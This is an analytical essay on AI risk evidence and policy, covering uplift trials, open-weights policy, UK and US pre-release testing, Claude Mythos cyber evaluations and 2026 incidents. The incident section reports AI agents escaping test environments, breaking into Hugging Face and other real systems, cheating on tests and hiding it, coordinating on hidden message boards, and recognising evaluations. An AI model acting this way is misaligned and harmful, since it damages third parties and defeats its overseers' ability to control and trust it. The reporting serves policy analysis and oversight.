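The Mythos group did significantly better than six people with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided to count an average below 1.8 failures as a notable capability. The group using the newer Opus model did worse than the group using the older one, Opus 4.5. Trials this small are noisy, and the Opus 4.5 group also had four days rather than three. In another exercise, Anthropic asked ten biologists to plan a catastrophe with Mythos's help. All ten had the model, so graders had to judge for themselves how much it had contributed, as observers of the 2023 demonstrations did.

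In Amazon's far larger trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited 527 people with little or no specialist training and gave them fictional scenarios involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some planned with an unreleased model from the start, some planned without it, and some made a plan without it and then revised the plan with it. Those without the model had an ordinary search engine.

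Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if a measure of plan quality improved by at least a tenth of its scale, and the improvement was statistically significant and appeared in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then changed the model's training and its content filter, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold when retested.

Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's or better in 69 per cent of the chemical cases and 19 per cent of the biological ones, yet there was no material uplift in either field. An evaluator who had looked only at the model's answers would have reached a much more alarming conclusion. The model may still have helped, because the standard for material uplift is strict. A model that greatly improved new plans would not meet it if it did little for existing ones. Nobody had tried to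 carry out the plans the experts judged.

### The cybersecurity trial

Cyberattacks are easier to test because participants can attack a practice system and either succeed or fail. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run such a trial between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave half of the 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to carry out three simulated attacks, each with several stages (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

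Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but neither this difference nor most of the differences in completion were statistically significant. AI helped novices most with the opening questions, which suggests that it may encourage more people to try an attack even if it doesn't help many of them finish.

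Half of the participants with access to AI had requests refused, which slowed them down. The trial therefore partly measured the safeguards, whereas Hong and colleagues had switched off the classifiers to measure how much the models themselves could help. A government deciding whether to allow a chatbot that runs on a company's servers needs both kinds of result. For an open model, the result without safeguards matters more, because users can remove the safeguards.

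### What a null result rules out

A trial that finds no significant effect rules out only effects outside its confidence interval, at the chosen level of confidence. It does not show that the effect is zero. The interval in the laboratory trial extends to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI raising the completion rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 per cent of people without AI and 40.4 per cent of those with it to complete the core tasks. Because so few in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

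The trial ruled out the very large effects that some people feared, at least for the models and novices it tested. That was informative because biologists and expert forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. According to a co-author's account of the trial (METR, 2026), several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

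Inconclusive evidence has led to opposite decisions. RAND's researchers saw no significant difference and concluded that the models didn't substantially increase the risk. Anthropic couldn't rule out uplift from Opus 4 and strengthened its safeguards. Both responses can be reasonable, but they put the burden of proof on different sides. A trial with ten people in each group will almost never be enough to meet that burden, whether a company has to show that a model is safe or a regulator has to show that it is dangerous.

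Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and four new frontier models had appeared while it was running. The cybersecurity results, published in May 2026, covered models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The next month, Anthropic reported in a system card that Mythos 5 was far better at developing exploits than Opus 4.8, a successor to Opus 4.1. A null result for an old model can still provide a baseline for later trials, but it can't justify much confidence about a new model.

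According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a government, but took a team of four more than a year. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. Trials of novices also can't answer some important questions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. Examples can't establish uplift without a comparison. But a trial of beginners doesn't refute the claim, because a determined group might include trained biologists. METR expects trials of expert teams to be much harder to run.

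More recent judgements are less reassuring. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the public evidence, notes that the case for the claim about experts rests mostly on tests in which people worked with the model and found its judgement inadequate.

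Even a precise measurement of uplift would leave harm uncertain, because attacks don't necessarily rise in proportion to the number of people who can make a weapon. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasters' estimate of how uplift affects risk, a judgement that no trial can test. If a repeat of the laboratory trial found a larger effect, with AI making novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high.

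### The NTIA's decision on open model weights

In 2024, the US government had to apply this kind of evidence to a policy decision. Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to study open models, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), took on the work. NTIA asked for public comments in February, in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), and reported on 30 July.

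NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) considered marginal risks and benefits, the approach Kapoor and colleagues had recommended. According to the advocacy group Public Knowledge, it found insufficient evidence to justify restricting open weights. NTIA also saw substantial benefits, saying in its fact sheet (2024) that open models made AI available to small companies, researchers, non-profit organisations and individuals.

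The NTIA didn't conclude that open models were safe. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and act if necessary. Collecting evidence could include compelling developers to submit to audits and disclose information, FedScoop reported, and this could apply to closed models too. A summary by the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* lists what evaluation would involve:

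- measuring how long it takes for abilities in the leading closed models to appear in open ones;
- developing benchmarks and definitions that could lead to action;
- keeping enough technical, legal and social-science expertise in government to judge the evidence.

If the evidence warranted it, the government could then restrict access to models or reduce the risk in other ways.

The NTIA left the benchmarks for later, so it did not say how much uplift would have changed its mind. By its own reasoning, however, a well-run trial in which people with an open model did much better than people with only the internet would have counted heavily in favour of restrictions. Evidence that a closed model had a dangerous ability and that open models were only a few months behind would also have counted heavily, because the government would have had little time to prepare.

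It was reasonable in July 2024 to call the published evidence insufficient. RAND and OpenAI had found no significant effect, but their studies were too small to settle the question. Monitoring is harder to defend as a complete answer, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release if it turns out to be dangerous. The NTIA's approach therefore works best if dangerous abilities appear first in closed models and the government notices them before open models catch up.

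Less than six months after the report came out, Trump revoked the order that had called for it. Since then, part of what the NTIA wanted the government to watch for has happened. Anthropic now believes that a closed model can help people who have basic training make known weapons, and it relies on safeguards to prevent this. The compute needed for a given level of performance has also been falling quickly, which makes it easier for other developers to build an equally capable model and publish its weights.

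The evidence on open models has improved less. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It also uses DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, to argue that comparing models only at release isn't enough. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get past a model's safeguards, and users can weaken those safeguards by training the model further.

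A more useful trial would compare people using the open model, people using a closed model and people using only the internet. It would have to finish before the weights were published. METR's plan for trials twice a year doesn't cover this case, because it relies on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release. Amazon has shown that a company can run a large trial and fix a problem before release, but the participants in that trial only wrote plans. An eight-week laboratory trial would delay an open model's release by at least two months, and longer if the researchers had to recruit people first.

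## Government testing of models before release

The NTIA's 2024 plan for open models relied on the government noticing dangerous abilities in closed models first. Uplift trials are usually too slow for that, so governments have mostly turned to having officials or outside experts test models before release.

### How the two institutes work

Rishi Sunak's government opened Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2023. It is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the science and technology department. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST. Both depend on companies agreeing to share their models.

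CAISI gets access to models through agreements with developers. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done what they asked. Experts from across government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

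Britain's AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 leading systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compares what models can do using fixed sets of problems called task suites. It also asks experts to probe a model's safeguards and records how long they take to find a general way past them. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, but the experts could still get past some protections in every system they tested.

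The institute published that report, its first public overview, in December 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people. The report makes no policy recommendations. The institute's evidence is mainly about capability, and ministers have to judge whether a rule would reduce the harm and be worth its cost.

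### Anthropic's tests of Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers so they could start securing important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to.

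Mythos gained this ability through general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not through training specifically for it. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Here, capability uncertainty affected the developer as well as the government.

For most of the searches, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a computing environment with no internet connection, told the model to find a security flaw, and left it to work. They also compared it with Opus 4.6 on two tests:

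- Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times when they repeated the experiment.
- They ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos reached level 5, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets.

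The searches were also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total and found a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other problems.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful, and outsiders could check only a little of this evidence at the time because over 99 per cent of the flaws were unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims were hard to verify. They published digital fingerprints of several unreleased findings, which will let outsiders confirm later that Anthropic had them in April.

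Professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reports. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if the unreviewed findings were similar, Anthropic had found over a thousand more critical flaws. But the company sent its most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 reports may not be typical.

### The British results

The UK institute provided a more independent check. In its capture-the-flag tasks, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden flag. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

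Those tasks test separate skills, whereas a real attack can require dozens of steps. The AI Security Institute therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" simulates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates a network that controls industrial equipment. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's later tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos.

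| Model | Full attacks on "The Last Ones" | Full attacks on "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |

The first version of Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise success rate. For three successes in ten attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent, and the improvement from three to six could easily be chance. The result on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of progress, because no model had completed it before.

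An attacker who could make five independent attempts, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). On a real network, though, the first failure might alert the defenders.

The institute also estimates how fast these abilities are improving. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, then finds the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second, which is a big difference for a government planning a law.

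Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The AI Security Institute doesn't yet know whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Mythos completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test suite could no longer measure the limit of its abilities.

### From a test score to harm

The conditions of these tests could make a model look either less or more dangerous than it is. The AI Security Institute limited each attempt on a cyber range to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. But the model started with access to the network, and there were no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone had got it into the network, but could not say whether it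 would succeed against well-defended systems.

That conclusion is about capability, and most of the uncertainty about harm remains. The damage also depends on how many people would use such a model to attack, how many organisations have weak defences, and how quickly they can repair them. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to help defenders more than attackers eventually, but it acknowledges that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, and testing a model is not enough to determine which side will benefit more.

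Still, a model's capabilities lead more directly to harm with cyberattacks than with biological weapons. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices had to do the physical work themselves, and AI helped them only modestly. A model that can carry out most of a cyberattack leaves much less for the user to do. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. There was no comparison group, so this doesn't measure uplift, but it suggests that limited skill would be less of a barrier to attackers than it was to novices in earlier trials.

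### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed his order on frontier models eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Government testing had begun well before that, so Mythos changed the president's position more than it changed what officials could do. Trump doesn't mention Mythos in the order, but it is reasonable to infer that it influenced him, given the timing, reporting such as Cameron's, and the order's focus on the field in which Mythos had caused alarm.

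Much of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about cyber defence. Trump gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening the government's systems and to make security tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches.

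Section 3 deals with the models themselves. Trump gave officials 60 days to set up a review scheme, which works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmarking process to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
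3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. They get early access to help protect critical infrastructure.

Developers' participation is voluntary. Trump added that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. On 12 June, the administration used export controls against two Anthropic models.

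The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, so officials may see a model well before the public does. Proposals in May ranged from about 14 days to 90, which suggests the 30-day figure was a compromise rather than an estimate of how long testing takes. A month may be enough for automated cyber tests, but not for an eight-week laboratory trial.

Trump didn't specify in the order what should happen if a model's test results are alarming. Officials could warn the developer, help choose the partners or use powers from other laws, but the order gives them no power to delay a release.

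### How the reasoning differs from 2023

Biden and Trump justified their orders differently and asked companies for different things.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main security dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks and other threats to national security |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations for most models, until officials wrote a better definition | Cyber capability above a classified threshold |
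| What developers do | Report to the government by law | Share models if they choose |
| Evidence cited for the danger | None | None |

Trump wrote that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", and almost all the measures that follow concern cybersecurity. He gave no general account of catastrophic risk and didn't mention biological weapons or systems that escape human control.

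This narrower argument is easier to defend. By June 2026, a developer and a foreign government had published tests that supported the claim about cyber capability, though Trump didn't cite them. In 2023 Biden had no comparable public evidence that models could substantially help someone make a weapon.

The designation covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, though it might be more dangerous than one above it. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

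Trump's order also avoids the main problem with compute thresholds, but developers have less certainty because the threshold is secret and they have to ask the government whether a model exceeds it.

Biden imposed a legal duty based on weak public evidence of danger. Trump had stronger evidence, which persuaded him to set up reviews but not to make them compulsory. They differed mainly in their view of cost, the fourth claim in the chain of justification. Trump opened his order by refusing to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

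### The unpublished framework

The White House said that officials had finished the review framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials discussed the framework with a larger group of companies, but the administration decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished when Conner wrote about it in mid-October.

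Some details of the framework leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". In September, a source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a new frontier model. Outsiders can't tell whether officials also have a precise, classified benchmark.

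Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, could not establish why officials kept the framework private. There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. The test questions might reveal which software flaws the NSA knows about or which attacks worry it most. Developers who saw the questions might also train their models on them, deliberately or accidentally, and the scores would then mean little.

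These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. An attacker would learn little from the length of a review, the rules for protecting a company's secrets or the qualifications of a trusted partner. Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, because developers could aim to stay just below it. But the British institute published Mythos's success rates, the number of attempts and the weaknesses of its tests without explaining how to carry out an attack. The White House could publish a similar account of its evidence and keep the questions classified.

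Without one, outsiders can't tell whether officials have set the threshold so high that it misses dangerous models or so low that it delays harmless ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

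Independent assessors with security clearances could check the evidence without disclosing it. The public would still have to trust the assessors, but would no longer depend entirely on the agency whose judgement was in question. The Federation accepts that this would take more time and money, and a review of up to 30 days leaves little time for it.

Secrecy also affects companies. Semafor noted that companies the White House had not briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to take part. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry didn't know who the trusted partners were, although early access to a leading model could have commercial as well as defensive value.

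In September a coalition of 28 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, arguing that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of its reviews (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Defenders of secrecy can reply that a voluntary scheme needs less public justification than a law. That reply is weaker if companies fear the consequences of refusing, and it would fail if Congress let officials use the same secret tests to block a release.

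### What testing before release can miss

Voluntary testing covers only the models that companies agree to share. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the British institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. Conner asks whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

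The American scheme also excludes open models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The NTIA had asked the US government to measure this gap. If the shorter gap also applied to Mythos, an open model with similar abilities would appear between August and November 2026. It might take longer, because Mythos was far ahead of the earlier trend.

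Nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so leaving such models out of testing is hard to justify on safety grounds. One practical explanation is that Chinese companies make the best open models and would be unlikely to volunteer for an American security review. Officials can still use tests of closed models to anticipate what open models may soon be able to do, but based on the British figures, they would have only a few months to prepare.

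Testing can also be dangerous itself. Britain's AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after an incident it reported in August and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Models often recognise when they are being tested, which makes reassuring results less reliable. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

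A success in a test is much stronger evidence about a model's abilities than a failure. Mythos completed "The Last Ones", which proved that it could attack a network of the kind used in that test. Its first failure on "Cooling Tower" proved very little, because the model got stuck before reaching the industrial equipment, and a newer version of the same model completed the whole attack.

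## Incidents and misuse seen in deployed systems

Governments that want direct evidence of harm from AI have to look at past incidents, which bear on the second claim in the chain of justification, that a capability leads to harm. By late 2026 officials could cite many more incidents than in 2023, but the numbers are easy to misread.

### Why incident counts mislead

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect reports of harm, mostly from the news. AI companies publish threat reports about customers they have caught misusing their models. Government bodies sometimes publish notices, as Britain's AI Security Institute did in August 2026 after models misbehaved in its tests.

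Most of these sources don't report the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is an exception. After OpenAI disclosed a serious breach in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, or about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off the usual safeguards.

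Reporting is also uneven, because people find more incidents when they look for them. The earliest of Anthropic's cases dated from April, but the company didn't notice any until it started searching in July. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported that the company had found a fourth case by September. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added some less serious cases in October, including several on US government websites. The count rose because of the search, and would have risen even if the models had not changed.

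It also isn't obvious what to count. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, because four of them hit the same organisation. The AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in its tests but said they came from a few connected behaviours (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Counting actions gives a more alarming figure than counting causes, so people can choose the count that gives the impression they want.

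Most of the evidence comes from organisations with a stake in how people interpret it. Reporting misuse advertises a company's vigilance and the power of its model, while admitting a failure invites lawsuits. Anthropic judged its July cases to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend), and listed how they differed from OpenAI's breach. Anthropic may well be right, but it had a stake in the comparison because OpenAI is a competitor.

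### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in September 2025 both to get advice and to carry out attacks. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), they tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in some cases.

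MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, lists the campaign as having a "likely" Chinese connection. The entry appears to follow Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation. Anthropic didn't name the victims, so outsiders couldn't ask them what had happened.

If the account is accurate, it supports the first two claims in the chain. A model could do much of the work of a cyberattack, and somebody used it to break into real organisations. The campaign is much weaker evidence of marginal risk. State-backed hackers were breaking into such organisations long before they had AI, and nobody knows how this group would have done without Claude. Claude may mainly have let a few people attack more targets at once.

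Later that November, the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify about the campaign. Trump didn't cite the campaign in his June 2026 order.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covers 37 separately labelled groups. A government can't infer a trend from that number, because the company may have had more malicious customers, more customers overall, or better ways of catching malicious ones.

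### AI agents that broke into other organisations

The breach that prompted Anthropic's review is the best documented of the 2026 incidents. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had entered the company's network and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts, and it didn't yet know whose AI was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models, while taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards, had got out of the closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers.

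The victim and the developer therefore agree on the basic facts. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated further. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that can act on their own). About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in the attack (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents had also found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide it.

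TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the investigators did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how the company responded. A regulator would most want to know about these matters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had early signs of trouble. In September, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details", in a letter quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had also used an old German wiki as a message board, and that the company seems to have known about it for months before the public did.

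Three other organisations disclosed break-ins or unauthorised actions from their tests that summer. The incidents had different causes, though news reports tended to group them all as AI "going rogue".

| Who ran or commissioned the test | How the models reached outside systems |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | They exploited an unknown software flaw to get out |
| Anthropic | A contractor's test environment had an internet connection by mistake |
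| Meta | The same contractor made the same kind of mistake |
| AI Security Institute | The institute gave them internet access on purpose |

In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, the company had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. When the models found real companies online, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, decided it was still in a simulation, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models behave better, but acknowledged that three uncontrolled cases can't establish that.

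Which rule would help depends on the cause. If a contractor leaves a connection open, security standards for test environments could fix the problem. Those standards would help less if models can get out on their own, as OpenAI's did, and then hide their activity.

All four organisations' incidents occurred in tests for which developers had reduced the safeguards that customers' models have. They are strong evidence that models can break into real systems that nobody asked them to attack. The evidence of serious harm is much weaker. The worst result Anthropic found was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

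### How American politicians used the breach

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's admission. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Lieu's office cited the Hugging Face breach and said the danger was "no longer theoretical" (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

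The breach can't have been the original reason for the bill. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. Citing new evidence for an existing proposal isn't improper, but the breach is a poor match for this one. It happened during a structured test, and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that companies would have to report incidents only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

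A shutdown power would probably have made little difference either. OpenAI could already switch off its models but didn't stop them in time, and it deactivated the research prototype only after the breach. The incident is good evidence for the first claim in the chain and some evidence for the second, but Lieu and Moran's argument also depended on the third, that their rule would reduce the harm.

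Other politicians asked for information. Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen cited the breach when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies what they needed to assess its models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026). These requests fit the evidence better because much of what happened was still unknown.

The same events did not persuade everyone. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that in mid-September Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Johnson's argument was mainly about the fourth claim, cost. He feared that a moratorium would let China take the lead, and more incidents would not necessarily address that concern.

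### Deaths of minors who used chatbots

Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to one of its companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Other families later brought similar cases, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

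The families had records of the conversations, so what the chatbots wrote is better documented than why the children died. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case, before any jury had decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

Counting cases can't show whether chatbots cause teenage suicides. Suppose a million teenagers use a chatbot, and one teenager in 10,000 dies by suicide each year. About 100 users would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it caused 20 more deaths, nobody could detect the increase from a handful of lawsuits. Researchers would need a fair comparison group, as in an uplift trial, but lonely or depressed teenagers may be more likely to use chatbots.

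Governments acted without waiting for that research. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. The next month California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. When he signed it, he referred to young people harmed by unregulated technology. Garcia had supported the bill. Newsom has signed several AI laws, including measures on deepfake pornography, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

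These deaths support the second claim in the chain, but there is considerable doubt about whether chatbots caused them. The California law is still easy to defend because a reminder and a crisis procedure cost little to provide and address how the families say the chatbots caused harm. Banning all chatbots for minors would need much better evidence, since it would also take away whatever help other teenagers get from them.

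### The dispute over present and future harms

In the week of the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, wrote to Sunak calling the summit a "missed opportunity". They complained that the government was focusing on speculative dangers and had left out the people AI was already harming, such as workers fired by an algorithm and people unfairly profiled by lenders. Other critics pointed to voice-cloning fraud and to the low-paid workers who sort disturbing material used to train AI models.

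The critics were right that the evidence for harms from deployed systems was better. In the Netherlands, for example, the tax authority used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign, and it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. In this case, officials could study the victims, the software and the losses.

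The critics also claimed that focusing on future dangers diverted attention from present ones. The usual answer is that Biden's order covered both. Besides its rules for frontier models, it called for guidance on discrimination in housing and in hiring by federal contractors, principles for employers who use AI, and ways of labelling AI-generated content. Vice President Kamala Harris argued in London on the day the summit opened that someone who loses health coverage because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat.

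That answer fits the American order better than the British summit, which was mainly about frontier AI. Even in the order, the compulsory reporting applied to the largest models, while much of what it said about discrimination was guidance. This doesn't show that Biden cared less about discrimination, because an employer who discriminated with an algorithm was already breaking the law, whereas no law required a company to report that its model might help someone make a weapon.

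The little experimental evidence on displacement points against it. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. They studied the public, however, who can worry about both, while a ministry with a fixed number of staff may have to choose which to work on.

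### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

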